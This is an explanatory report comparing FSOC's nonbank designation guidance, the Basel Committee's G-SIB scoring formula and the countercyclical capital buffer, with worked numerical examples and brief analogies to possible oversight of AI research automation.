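The statute has not changed since the ruling, but FSOC rewrote its guidance in 2019 and 2023 and proposed another revision in March 2026.

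| Question | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must FSOC address risky activities before it turns to a firm? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it weigh costs and benefits before designating? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it assess how likely the firm is to get into distress? | Yes | No | Yes, but distress need not be reasonably likely |
| What counts as a threat? | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support economic activity | Severe damage to the economy |
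| Does the firm have an off-ramp, a way to avoid designation by fixing the problem? | Only through contact with FSOC during the review | Only through contact with FSOC during the review | FSOC identifies remedies early and generally expects results within 180 days |

The 2019 version gave MetLife's side most of what it had argued for. FSOC expected to consider individual companies only rarely, such as when no financial regulator had authority over the activity in question. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), which took effect in January 2024, reversed this approach and restored much of the freedom FSOC had claimed in 2014.

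The reversal would probably have survived Collyer's criticism about vulnerability, because this time FSOC stated openly that it was dropping the assessment of likelihood. But her ruling on costs rested on the statute, which FSOC cannot change by explaining its decision. The law firm Venable noted in *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023) that a company might raise the lack of a cost-benefit analysis in future litigation. FSOC has not designated any company under the 2023 guidance, so none has had occasion to do so.

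The 2026 proposal returns to the 2019 approach and follows the MetLife ruling on both costs and the likelihood of distress, as lawyers writing for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) point out. It may not go as far on likelihood as MetLife wanted. FSOC would use market prices, accounting models or historical examples to assess how likely distress is, but only to judge how much good a designation would do. It would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely, because it considers the failure of financial companies unpredictable.

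A simple model shows how likelihood affects the comparison of costs and benefits. Let *q* be the yearly probability that a company gets into distress, *H* the harm to the economy if it does, *r* the fraction of that harm that supervision would prevent, and *C* the yearly cost of designation. Leaving aside any effect of supervision on *q* itself, designation is worthwhile when

*qrH* > *C*.

Suppose a company's failure would cause $1 trillion of harm and supervision would prevent a tenth of it. Designation is then worth $1 billion a year if the annual chance of distress is 1%, and $100 million if it is 0.1%. If designation costs $500 million a year, FSOC should designate the company in the first case but not in the second, even though its failure would be equally disastrous in both. This is the best argument for considering likelihood. But nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance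 for a large insurer, and the harm and the share of it that supervision would prevent are hardly better known.

Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), which the consumer group sent with two other organizations, objects to the cost-benefit analysis because costs to firms are far easier to calculate than the benefit of avoiding a crisis, which may tilt the comparison toward inaction. It also points out that Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank appeared sound immediately before they failed. FSOC's proposal partly answers the first concern, since it would let FSOC use ranges and weigh benefits it cannot quantify.

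FSOC would also still have to estimate the cost of standards that the Federal Reserve writes only after designation. For a company that behaves much like a bank, FSOC proposes to use as a stand-in the rules for bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets. It offers no equivalent for insurers, which made up three of the four companies it has designated.

The off-ramp is the main new part of the procedure. After a preliminary review, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take, and it would generally expect them to deal with material risks within 180 days. A company could then avoid designation by reducing its risks, whereas GE Capital had to reduce its risks after designation to get out of it. The company would also learn what to change, which would address the insurance expert's complaint that Prudential never knew. FSOC concedes that costs could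 rise if the company carried out the steps only partly or if regulators took longer than expected.

As far as the public record shows, the proposal is not yet final. The Treasury Department announced that FSOC voted unanimously to issue it on March 25, 2026, and FSOC took comments until May 14. According to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), staff presented the comments to FSOC on July 15, when FSOC was still working toward a final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists votes on FSOC's budget and minutes at its September 29 meeting, but none on the guidance. The 2023 version, which FSOC has proposed to abandon, therefore appears to remain in force.

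Since March 2019, FSOC has required itself to consult the public before amending this guidance. This slows reversals but doesn't prevent them, and FSOC acknowledges that changing its approach again may create uncertainty for market participants. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, supports the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), but also wants the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act, which would be harder for a later Council to undo than guidance.

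### Activities or firms

Under an entity-based approach, FSOC names a company, which puts all of it under special rules. Under an activities-based approach, FSOC identifies a risky practice and asks the existing regulators to deal with it wherever it occurs. Under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would have to start with the practice and could turn to a company only if the regulators' response was inadequate.

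Suppose ten insurers all fund long-term investments with money that lenders can withdraw overnight. If FSOC designates only the largest, its costs rise, and the other nine can continue the practice with an advantage over it. Some of the business will probably move to them, and the total risk may hardly fall. A rule on overnight funding would cover all ten. FSOC makes both points in its proposal and adds that existing regulators generally know more than it does about particular companies and products.

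The main objection is that FSOC cannot make such a rule. Public Citizen notes that FSOC can only advise other agencies, which are free to ignore it. Its formal power here is to issue public, nonbinding recommendations under section 120 of the Act. If an activity has no federal or state regulator, FSOC can only report to Congress. The proposal adds a step in which FSOC would notify an agency of a risk in writing and ask what it planned to do by a certain date. This might shame a slow agency into acting. By contrast, FSOC's own members can vote to designate a company, which puts it under binding supervision.

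A regulator that looks at one activity at a time could also miss dangers that come from a combination. Heavy borrowing, short-term funding and a central place in the market may each be tolerable alone but dangerous when one company combines them. Public Citizen adds that FSOC's proposal to drop "destabilizing activities" from the vulnerabilities it considers would make it harder to stop a company from creating risky products and selling them to others. FSOC's reason is that the term was vague and circular. That may be true, but the deletion is odd in a plan that is supposed to put activities first.

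In *Back to the Future* (2026), the law firm Debevoise concludes that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". FSOC itself lists possible delay as the proposal's principal economic cost, because starting with activities and weighing costs and benefits may postpone action against a threat that designation would have addressed better. MetLife's designation took 17 months without these steps. FSOC would, however, keep its emergency power to waive the notice and hearing.

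Much of this dispute depends on whether some regulator has authority over the activity and is willing to use it. If one does, starting with the activity seems sensible, because the rule will cover every company and nobody has to prove that a particular one could bring down the economy. Otherwise, the activities-based stage mostly causes delay. States already regulate insurers, which helps explain why insurers fought federal designation so hard. An American council on AI research automation would have far fewer established regulators to turn to, so requiring it to try them first could leave it with little to do except wait.

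## How the Basel Committee scores systemically important banks

FSOC's members argued about each company separately, and sometimes about what their own test meant. The Basel Committee tries to settle such questions before it looks at any particular bank. Every year it applies a formula to data from the world's largest banks, and a bank that scores at least 130 normally counts as a global systemically important bank (G-SIB). The score represents the damage the bank's failure would do to the global financial system and economy. *Global systemically important banks*, the chapter of the Committee's rulebook that sets out the method, excludes the likelihood of failure. FSOC lost the MetLife case partly because it had been inconsistent about whether that likelihood counted.

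### The formula

The sample consists of the 75 largest banks by total exposures (roughly, everything a bank has lent, invested or promised), the previous year's G-SIBs, and any banks that national supervisors add. Each bank reports 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories. The first category, size, is total exposures. Cross-jurisdictional activity covers claims and debts outside the home country, because a bank active in many countries is harder to wind down. Interconnectedness covers ties to other financial firms. Substitutability covers services that customers would struggle to get elsewhere, and complexity covers holdings that would make a failed bank slow and costly to deal with.

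For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for the whole sample and multiplies by 10,000, which gives the bank's share in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The overall score is the weighted average of these shares:

*S* = 10,000 × Σ *w*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ / *X*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the bank's amount of indicator *i*, *X*ᵢ is the sample total, and *w*ᵢ is the weight. The table applies the formula to an invented bank, with invented amounts in billions of euros.

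| Category | Indicator | Weight | Bank | Sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 2,000 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims | 10% | 1,000 | 25,000 | 400 |
| | Liabilities | 10% | 600 | 20,000 | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 6.67% | 200 | 10,000 | 200 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 6.67% | 300 | 10,000 | 300 |
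| | Securities the bank has issued | 6.67% | 200 | 20,000 | 100 |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients | 6.67% | 24,000 | 200,000 | 1,200 |
| | Payments | 6.67% | 180,000 | 3,000,000 | 600 |
| | New shares and bonds underwritten | 3.33% | 240 | 8,000 | 300 |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 15,000 | 500,000 | 300 |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, face value | 6.67% | 7,000 | 700,000 | 100 |
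| | Level 3 assets, which have no observable market price | 6.67% | 21 | 700 | 300 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 80 | 4,000 | 200 |

The bank's category scores are 200 for size, 350 for cross-jurisdictional activity, 200 for interconnectedness, 700 for substitutability and 200 for complexity. Their average is 330. But the Committee caps the substitutability score at 500, which lowers the overall score to 290.

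The Committee added the cap after finding in 2013 that this category affected the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody more than intended. It hoped to replace the cap with a better method at its next review, but the cap is still in place. The Committee's *G-SIB assessment methodology review process* (2021) has since replaced the three-yearly reviews with continuous monitoring.

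### What a score costs

The score puts a bank in one of five buckets, each with its own capital surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the bank must meet it with common equity (shareholders' money). The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, its page of data behind the scores, gives the thresholds. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest list, gives the number of banks.

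| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

If the invented bank has €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it must hold €15 billion of extra capital at its score of 290. Without the cap, it would need €20 billion. The buckets make the requirement more gradual than FSOC's, which either applies to a company or does not. Still, this bank's requirement would rise by €5 billion if its score went from 329 to 330.

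Some indicators are much easier to move than others. Based on the sample totals for the end of 2024, a bank would have to cut its exposures by about €56 billion to lower its score by one point through the size indicator. It could achieve the same reduction by cutting its Level 3 assets by about €1.1 billion, because the whole sample held only €756 billion of them. This may help explain why the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that publishes the list, attributed most of the bucket changes in 2025 to complexity.

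### Little room for judgment

Supervisors can depart from the formula, including by adding a bank that scores below 130, but the Committee expects them to do so only in exceptional cases. They may consider the effects of a bank's failure but not its probability, and they may not give a bank credit for its country's arrangements for closing failed banks. They need documented evidence that others can verify, and the change must make a material difference to how the bank is treated.

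The standard of proof also depends on who proposes the change. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification for lowering the requirement than for raising it, because it might want to protect a national champion. The reverse is true for foreign supervisors. The Committee then makes recommendations to the FSB, which makes the final decisions with national authorities after consulting the Committee.

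This is guided discretion, but the Basel score normally decides the outcome, whereas FSOC's screen only selected companies for further study. Only supervisors take part in adjusting a score, so the bank gets no hearing like MetLife's. The bank can still check the arithmetic, because the Committee publishes the sample totals and thresholds. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must also publish their indicators, even if the Committee does not score them. Walker (2026) calculated in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that raising the €200 billion threshold to €350 billion would spare 24 banks this reporting.

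The Basel Committee has not settled whether the formula or judgment should decide some questions. For example, a French bank's loans in Germany count as cross-jurisdictional, although both countries belong to the European banking union, which has a common supervisor. In May 2026 the Committee agreed to consult on whether to write its treatment of such exposures into the framework.

A bank leaves the list the same way it joined, through the yearly calculation, with no need for a two-thirds council vote. If a bank drops to a lower bucket, the lower surcharge normally applies at once, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

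### A score that compares banks only with each other

Every indicator is a bank's share of a total, so the scores don't measure whether banks as a group have become more dangerous. If every bank doubled or halved its derivatives, no score would change.

The sample's total exposures grew from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, though inflation accounts for some of the growth and the sample changed slightly. A bank with 2% of the total would have had €1.3 trillion of exposures in 2013 and €2.2 trillion in 2024, but its size score would have been 200 both times. The Committee fixed the cutoff and the bucket thresholds at the end of 2012, but they apply to shares, so they do not correspond to any absolute level of danger.

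Whether a bank meets the cutoff depends heavily on the sample. In an extreme case, if the sample were 75 identical banks, each would score 133 and all would be G-SIBs, but with 80 identical banks, each would score 125 and none would be, however large or fragile they all were.

A relative score needs no adjustment for inflation, whereas FSOC had to plan regular reviews of its dollar thresholds. It is also a reasonable way to divide a burden among competitors once governments have decided to impose one. But it is a poor way to detect when a danger has begun. A score based on each company's share of all automated AI research would, like a frontier test, always flag some company, and it would barely change if every company automated its research at the same time. A proposed tier of systemically important AI institutions would need some absolute measure to avoid these problems.

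### The list so far

The 2026 list, published on November 25, names the same 29 banks as the 2025 list. BNP Paribas moved up to bucket 3 and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to bucket 1. In 2025, Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up and Deutsche Bank moved down (FSB, 2025). The 2024 list also had 29 banks, two of which changed buckets (Risk & Compliance, *FSB publishes 2024 G-SIB list*, 2024). One was Bank of America, which moved down a bucket and returned to its earlier one in 2025.

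That makes seven moves in three years among 29 banks. A bank's share of a huge total changes slowly, so the method's delay probably matters little. A list published in November uses data from the end of the previous year, so it is nearly 11 months out of date when it appears. That delay would matter for an indicator that changes as fast as OpenAI's success rates.

A stable list is weak evidence that the surcharges have made banks safer. Credit Suisse was a G-SIB when it nearly collapsed in March 2023 and UBS took it over with support from the Swiss state. Its score had correctly identified it as a bank whose failure would do wide damage, but the score was never meant to predict when a bank was close to failing.

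### Banks that shrink for the year-end

Most of the indicators measure a bank's position on the last day of its financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking briefly around that date and growing again in January, a practice known as window dressing. For the bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a drop in score from 330 to 329 would reduce its capital requirement by €5 billion.

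A bank's balance sheet may shrink in December for reasons other than window dressing. Clients may trade less over the holidays, and other taxes and rules may use the same date. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, therefore looked for a causal effect of the framework, using data from a quantitative impact study, in which the Basel Committee collects figures from banks to see how its rules affect them. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reported that window dressing by G-SIBs accounted for around half of the year-end contractions, and that the Committee found banks made sizeable adjustments, particularly in derivatives.

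Half of the contraction is a lot to come from a practice that defeats the purpose of the indicator, but that figure is not the share of banks that ended up in too low a bucket. A tiny dip can lower the surcharge of a bank just above a threshold, while even a large one makes no difference to the surcharge of a bank in the middle of its bucket.

Window dressing also harms competitors, because the scores are relative. Suppose one bank holds a tenth of the sample's derivatives and cuts them by a fifth for the year-end. Its overall score falls by 12 points. The sample total falls too, so a rival whose holdings stay at 5% of the original total sees its own score rise by 0.7 points. If the rival was at exactly 229, it now rounds to 230 and must hold more capital, even though its own business has not changed.

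In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed basing most indicators on averages over the year. The accuracy of these averages depends on how often banks measure. If a bank holds €100 billion of some asset every day except the last day of each quarter, when it holds €80 billion, its daily average is about €99.8 billion, but the average of its four quarter-end figures is €80 billion.

ISDA's *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024), which the derivatives association sent with two other trade groups, called the concern about window dressing unsupported by robust evidence, though the groups were willing to help improve the quality of data over the year. Neither side was disinterested, since the groups' members would pay for a stricter measure and the Committee's own researchers had produced the evidence against them. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments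 on October 16, more than two and a half years after the proposal, and opened a consultation on the wider method the same day.

### Why this regime has lasted

The US list of designated nonbanks has been empty since 2018, while the FSB still names 29 banks every year. Part of the difference comes from the assessment methods. FSOC assessed each company alone and could release them all, but the Basel formula scores banks by their shares of a total, which cannot all fall at once. The formula therefore keeps producing names, though this does not explain why governments keep acting on them.

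The formula may also give banks fewer grounds for a challenge. MetLife won by comparing FSOC's decision with FSOC's own guidance, whereas a bank that disliked its score would have to find an error in the figures or attack a method that applies equally to its rivals. Banks do still dispute the formula itself. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America opposed, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported, a Federal Reserve proposal to change how the US version of the surcharge counts short-term funding from financial markets. By December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its framework, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

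International agreement probably helps protect designations too. A new US administration could change FSOC's majority, but it could not remove a bank from the FSB's list by itself. This protection is limited, since Basel standards bind a bank only once its own country adopts them, and the dispute over the American surcharge shows that governments can still change the details.

Another explanation is that designation changes less for banks, which already have a supervisor and a capital requirement. The surcharge raises that requirement by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. MetLife, by contrast, faced a new federal supervisor and standards that nobody had yet written.

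Two other lists make this last explanation the most convincing. FSOC's designations of financial market utilities have lasted without a formula or an international agreement to protect them, and the utilities kept their existing regulators. The FSB used to name global systemically important insurers with an indicator-based method much like the one for banks, but it stopped in 2022, after insurance supervisors had moved toward monitoring risky activities across the whole sector. A formula and international backing were therefore not enough to preserve the insurer list. Two cases are not conclusive, but they suggest that a scoring formula would not by itself protect a similar regime for AI companies, most of which have no established supervisor.

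## How the countercyclical capital buffer is set and released

A G-SIB score hardly changes if all the large banks become riskier together. The countercyclical buffer is meant for that situation. National authorities raise it in a credit boom and release it in times of stress.

The main aim of the countercyclical capital buffer is to keep banks lending in a crisis, according to the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). Banks that have lost money often cut lending to stay above their required capital. Businesses that depend on loans then get into trouble, and the banks lose more. An authority that has built up a buffer in good times can then release it, so that banks can absorb losses without falling below their requirement. The buffer may also slow a credit boom by making loans more expensive. The Committee treats this as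 a side benefit, and it does not want authorities to use the buffer to manage the economic cycle or asset prices.

The central bank, the bank supervisor, the finance ministry or a committee makes the decision, depending on the country. The buffer applies equally to banks that contributed to the boom and banks that stayed out of it, since both can suffer when it ends. The decision does not designate any particular firm, and the guidance provides no hearing like MetLife's. A bank that falls short of the buffer faces limits on dividends and other payouts.

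### The calculation

The authority first divides credit by GDP. Credit here means all the debt of households and nonfinancial businesses, including bonds and loans from abroad. If only bank loans counted, lending could move to other firms and the boom would not show up in the ratio. The Committee leaves out government debt because it tends to rise in recessions and fall in good times, which would make credit cycles harder to see.

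The second step is to estimate the ratio's long-run trend with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in economics for separating a trend from the fluctuations around it. The filter picks the trend values *g* that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*y*ₜ − *g*ₜ)² + λ Σ [(*g*ₜ − *g*ₜ₋₁) − (*g*ₜ₋₁ − *g*ₜ₋₂)]²

Here *y*ₜ is the credit-to-GDP ratio in quarter *t*. The first part grows when the trend is far from the data, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. The smoothing parameter λ sets the balance between them. When λ is zero, the trend copies the data, and when λ is very high, the trend becomes a straight line.

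Basel sets λ to 400,000, whereas economists studying business cycles with quarterly data usually set it to 1,600. Drehmann and Yetman (2018), in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, explain that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles, and that the usual conversion multiplies 1,600 by the fourth power of that ratio, which gives roughly 400,000. Both work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee.

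The Basel filter is also one-sided, meaning the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter. An ordinary two-sided filter would also use later data, which an authority does not have when it decides on the buffer.

The last step subtracts the trend from the ratio and converts the resulting gap, in percentage points, into a buffer guide, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

- If the gap is 2 points or less, the guide is zero.
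- If the gap is between 2 and 10 points, the guide is 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.
- If the gap is 10 points or more, the guide is 2.5%.

Suppose a country has a GDP of €1 trillion and private credit of €1.56 trillion, and the trend ratio is 150%. The ratio is 156%, so the gap is 6 points. That is halfway between 2 and 10, and the guide is half of the maximum, or 1.25%. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in that country, would need €2.5 billion of extra capital. (A linear schedule like this could also convert a measure of research automation into a graded duty.)

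The Committee wanted the lower threshold to give at least two or three years' warning of a crisis without requiring capital in normal times. It wanted the guide to reach its maximum before major crises such as Japan's in the 1990s and the American one in 2007. As with FSOC's screen, the evidence that the thresholds worked came largely from the crises the designers had in mind when they chose them. The thresholds also don't adjust for how much credit a country normally has. A gap of 10 percentage points is a quarter of a trend ratio of 40%, but only a twentieth of a trend ratio of 200%.

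The Committee's guidance includes UK figures for the years around the 2007 crisis. The last column below applies the schedule to them, although no such buffer existed then.

| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q1 | 121.4% | 121.1% | 0.3 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4% | 122.6% | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005 Q3 | 130.5% | 126.1% | 4.4 | 0.75% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3% | 128.1% | 6.2 | 1.31% |
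| 2006 Q3 | 140.7% | 130.7% | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3% | 136.3% | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3% | 147.5% | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The gap passed 2 points three years before the crisis, which the Committee dates to the third quarter of 2007, but it reached 10 points only one year before. If banks had received 12 months' notice, the full 2.5% buffer would have taken effect about when the crisis began. It would also have been too small. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) cites Bank of England analysis suggesting that UK banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending.

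The last row shows that the gap can also keep growing when an authority should be releasing any buffer it has. By early 2009 the UK was deep in recession, yet the gap was still growing, partly because GDP was falling. The same happens in the invented country if GDP drops by 4% while credit stays at €1.56 trillion. The ratio rises to 162.5%, the gap rises to about 12 points, and the guide doubles to its maximum. The Committee therefore warns that it may be wrong to follow the guide when the guide has risen only because GDP has slowed or fallen.

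A country's own gap can also miss a crisis that comes from abroad. In the year before the 2007 crisis, Germany's gap averaged −11 points and Switzerland's about 1. The guide would have been at or near zero in both countries, but their banking systems got into trouble through their international exposures.

### The freedom to depart from the guide

EU law follows "guided discretion", according to a European legal text reproduced by Lexaris, a collection of legislation. National authorities must publish the buffer guide every quarter. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, can advise them on how to calculate the gap and what else to consider (ESRB, 2014).

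The Basel rules give authorities wide discretion over the buffer. Authorities must calculate the gap, disclose it regularly and take it into account, but it need not be the main reason for a decision. They can set a rate above or below the guide if they explain the choice publicly. The Basel Committee expects them to review the buffer at least every quarter and to comment in public at least once a year, or whenever they change it. The guidance does not give anyone the power to overrule an authority whose explanation is poor. This is a much weaker constraint than the G-SIB method, in which supervisors may override a score only in exceptional cases.

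The Committee chose the gap after comparing it with other indicators, most of which had an obvious flaw. Property and share prices rise above trend in a boom, but they tend to fall back long before banks are in trouble, so a buffer tied to them would be released too early. Low bank losses indicate good times but do not distinguish ordinary ones from dangerous ones. Bank profits worked well as a signal in Britain and the United States before 2007 but poorly almost everywhere else. The Committee still encourages authorities to check the gap against asset prices, credit surveys, growth and borrowers' ability to repay.

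### Notice, release and lending abroad

Authorities announce an increase in the buffer up to 12 months before it takes effect, which gives banks time to raise capital or retain profits. A sudden increase could itself cause banks to cut lending. A reduction takes effect immediately, because a delayed release would be useless in a crisis. The notice period means that authorities may have to recognize a boom a year or more before it ends.

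There is no formula for releasing the buffer. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, found that the credit gap is the best indicator for building up the buffer, while credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, are better for timing its release. Spreads jump as soon as distress appears, whereas credit can keep growing for some time. But spreads can also jump for unrelated reasons, so the Basel Committee advises against relying on them alone.

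After a release, banks may in principle use the freed capital as they like, though a supervisor can stop them from paying it out to shareholders if that seems imprudent. The Committee recommends that authorities state how long they expect the release to last. A bank that expects the requirement to return in six months has good reason to keep the capital rather than lend against it.

Reciprocity extends the buffer to foreign banks. If Sweden sets a buffer of 2%, the same rate applies to a German bank's loans to Swedish borrowers, and German supervisors enforce it. Each bank's requirement is the average of the rates in the countries where it lends, weighted by its credit exposures. A bank with 70% of its exposures in a country with a 1% buffer and 30% in one with a 2.5% buffer would need a buffer of 1.45%.

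Without reciprocity, foreign banks could take over the business that domestic banks gave up, and the boom would continue. The home authority may demand more than the host country's rate but not less. Reciprocity is mandatory only up to 2.5%, so a country that wants a higher buffer can impose the excess on its own banks but cannot count on other countries to apply it to theirs. An AI trigger that only one country adopted would have a similar gap in coverage.

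### The dispute over the trend

The strongest criticism of the guide is that nobody can measure the trend reliably until years later. *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) compared two versions of the US gap from 1980 to 2010, one using only the data up to each quarter and the other using the whole period. With Basel's smoothing parameter, the two versions had opposite signs in 27% of quarters, and the revisions were nearly as large as the gap.

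Most of this came from changes in the estimated trend, and little came from corrections to the credit and GDP figures. When credit rises quickly, the latest figures do not show whether the rise is permanent or temporary, and the filter's estimate of the trend changes as later figures come in.

Edge and Meisenzahl, both economists at the Federal Reserve, then counted an alarm whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its values up to that point. Only 40% of the quarters with alarms were still in the top tenth in hindsight, so many of the alarms were false. There were few misses, since the gap had given an alarm in 91% of the quarters that were in the top tenth in hindsight.

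Edge and Meisenzahl estimated how two such alarms might have affected lending and interest rates. A 2% buffer imposed at the end of 2001, as the economy was coming out of a recession, would have led banks to cut lending by $45 billion to $141 billion. For mid-2003 the range was $53 billion to $162 billion. Interest rates on loans would probably have risen only slightly. The study did not estimate the benefits of a buffer, and it accepted that officials using judgment might have ignored an alarm in a recession.

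Whether a 40% success rate is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Under the expected-cost rule, *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*), an authority should act on such an alarm if a miss would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. A banking crisis probably does far more than 1.5 times as much harm as a temporary reduction in lending. This is only a rough guide, because Edge and Meisenzahl counted an alarm as correct if credit still looked excessive in hindsight, whether or not a crisis followed.

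That definition matters for the 2003 alarm. In the Basel Committee's figures, the US gap was between 8 and 10 points in the year to mid-2003 and never fell below 6.9 before the 2007 crisis. An authority that built a buffer in 2003 and kept it would have had it when the crisis came, but would also have imposed the cost four years early. The alarm was therefore arguably premature and not simply false.

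*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a BIS reply to criticisms of the gap, concedes that many of them have merit, including some about measurement, but argues that others misinterpret the buffer's purpose and the indicator's role. The paper describes the gap as a warning sign for authorities to weigh, one that has been robust across many countries and crises.

In *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, the economist James Hamilton (2016) showed that the filter produces smooth cycles that appear predictable even when the original data move at random. Using only past data keeps future information out of the filter's estimates, but it does not remove these artificial cycles.

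Hamilton also showed that if the statistical model behind the filter were true, researchers could estimate λ from the data. For common economic series the estimates were around 1, compared with the usual 1,600, and at that value the trend follows the data so closely that almost no gap remains. He proposed instead predicting each value from four consecutive earlier ones and treating the prediction error as the gap. For credit, the forecast horizon would be about five years.

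Drehmann and Yetman accepted Hamilton's criticisms in principle but argued that authorities should judge each measure by how well it predicts crises. They tested the measures on 42 economies and 34 banking crises, using only the data up to each quarter. Their score is the probability that a measure is higher in a randomly chosen quarter before a crisis than in a randomly chosen ordinary quarter. A perfect measure scores 1, and one that is no better than chance scores 0.5.

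| Measure | One quarter before a crisis | Four quarters before | Twelve quarters before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel credit gap | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Five-year growth in the credit-to-GDP ratio | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Hamilton's method, applied to the credit-to-GDP ratio | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Hamilton's method did badly because its estimated coefficients changed a great deal as new data arrived. It often performed best when Drehmann and Yetman estimated it with data from the whole period, but no authority has future data. A later BIS paper, *Which credit gap is better at predicting financial crises?* (2020), improved it by estimating one set of coefficients for all 41 economies in its sample. This version did slightly better than the Basel gap, and an authority using it would make about one fewer wrong call in ten years.

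The BIS tested the Basel gap, an indicator its own researchers had proposed, and found that simple credit growth over five years, which needs no filter, was statistically as good. The gap's more sophisticated trend seems to add little, and any sensible measure of rapid credit growth gives a useful but unreliable warning. An authority using the Basel gap would catch 91% of crises a year ahead if it tolerated false alarms in about two thirds of ordinary quarters.

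Drehmann and Yetman could compare the measures because they had 34 crises to test them on. There would be no such record for testing the Capability Surge Index, which one proposal offers as an AI counterpart to the credit gap.

### Few buffers when the pandemic came

When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, most countries' buffers were still at zero. Sweden had one of the largest, at 2.5%, and cut it to zero in March. The UK released its 1% buffer the same month, and Ireland also had 1% to release. The Federal Reserve has kept the US rate at zero since it adopted its framework in 2016.

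The notice period can leave an authority unprepared, as it did in Britain. In 2016 the Bank of England set out a plan to raise the buffer to 1%, starting with 0.5%, but released the first step that July after the vote to leave the EU. It began rebuilding the buffer in 2017. In 2019 it announced an increase to 2% and gave banks a year to comply, but the pandemic arrived before that deadline. The Bank could not have predicted either shock from credit figures.

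The Basel Committee describes the effect of the Swedish release as positive. The effect of releases in general is hard to separate from that of the government loan guarantees and cheap central bank funding provided at the same time. In earlier research, Edge and Meisenzahl cite estimates that banks reduce lending by $1.86 to $3.16 for each dollar of capital they lack. If a release worked equally well in reverse, freeing $10 billion of capital would support about $19 billion to $32 billion of loans. But it can work that way only for banks that are short of capital, because a bank with plenty to spare has little reason to lend more when its requirement falls.

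An explicit release may still help banks that are close to their limit. Regulators designed several other capital buffers for banks to use in hard times, but some authorities have found that banks are reluctant to go below them. If the authority lowers the requirement, a bank can use the capital without appearing weaker than its rivals.

### A buffer for normal times

Many authorities have since chosen to set a positive neutral rate, which keeps the buffer above zero when risks are neither high nor low, rather than wait for a credit boom. By November 2024, at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted this approach or were introducing it, with target rates between 0.5% and 2%. The UK, the Netherlands and Sweden chose 2%, while Australia and Hong Kong chose 1%. The Basel Committee permits a positive neutral rate but does not require one.

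The main reason for a positive neutral rate is that a pandemic or a war can hit banks when credit is growing normally. The Committee also mentions uncertainty about measuring risk, which may lead authorities to set the buffer too low or raise it too late. A positive neutral rate makes the timing of the first increase less important and lets banks build up capital while they are profitable.

Authorities set the neutral rate mostly from stress tests, past losses and judgment, not from the credit gap. The Dutch central bank set its 2% rate in proportion to the accumulated losses of Dutch banks between 2007 and 2016, which peaked at €12 billion. The European Central Bank has been developing two methods for the euro area. One, based on bank losses that other factors don't explain, suggests that a rate of 1% would cover all but the worst quarter of outcomes and 1.5% all but the worst tenth. The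 other simulates recessions at different levels of risk and gives a rate of about 1.3%. These methods give fairly similar results, but each depends on how severe a loss the authority wants to cover.

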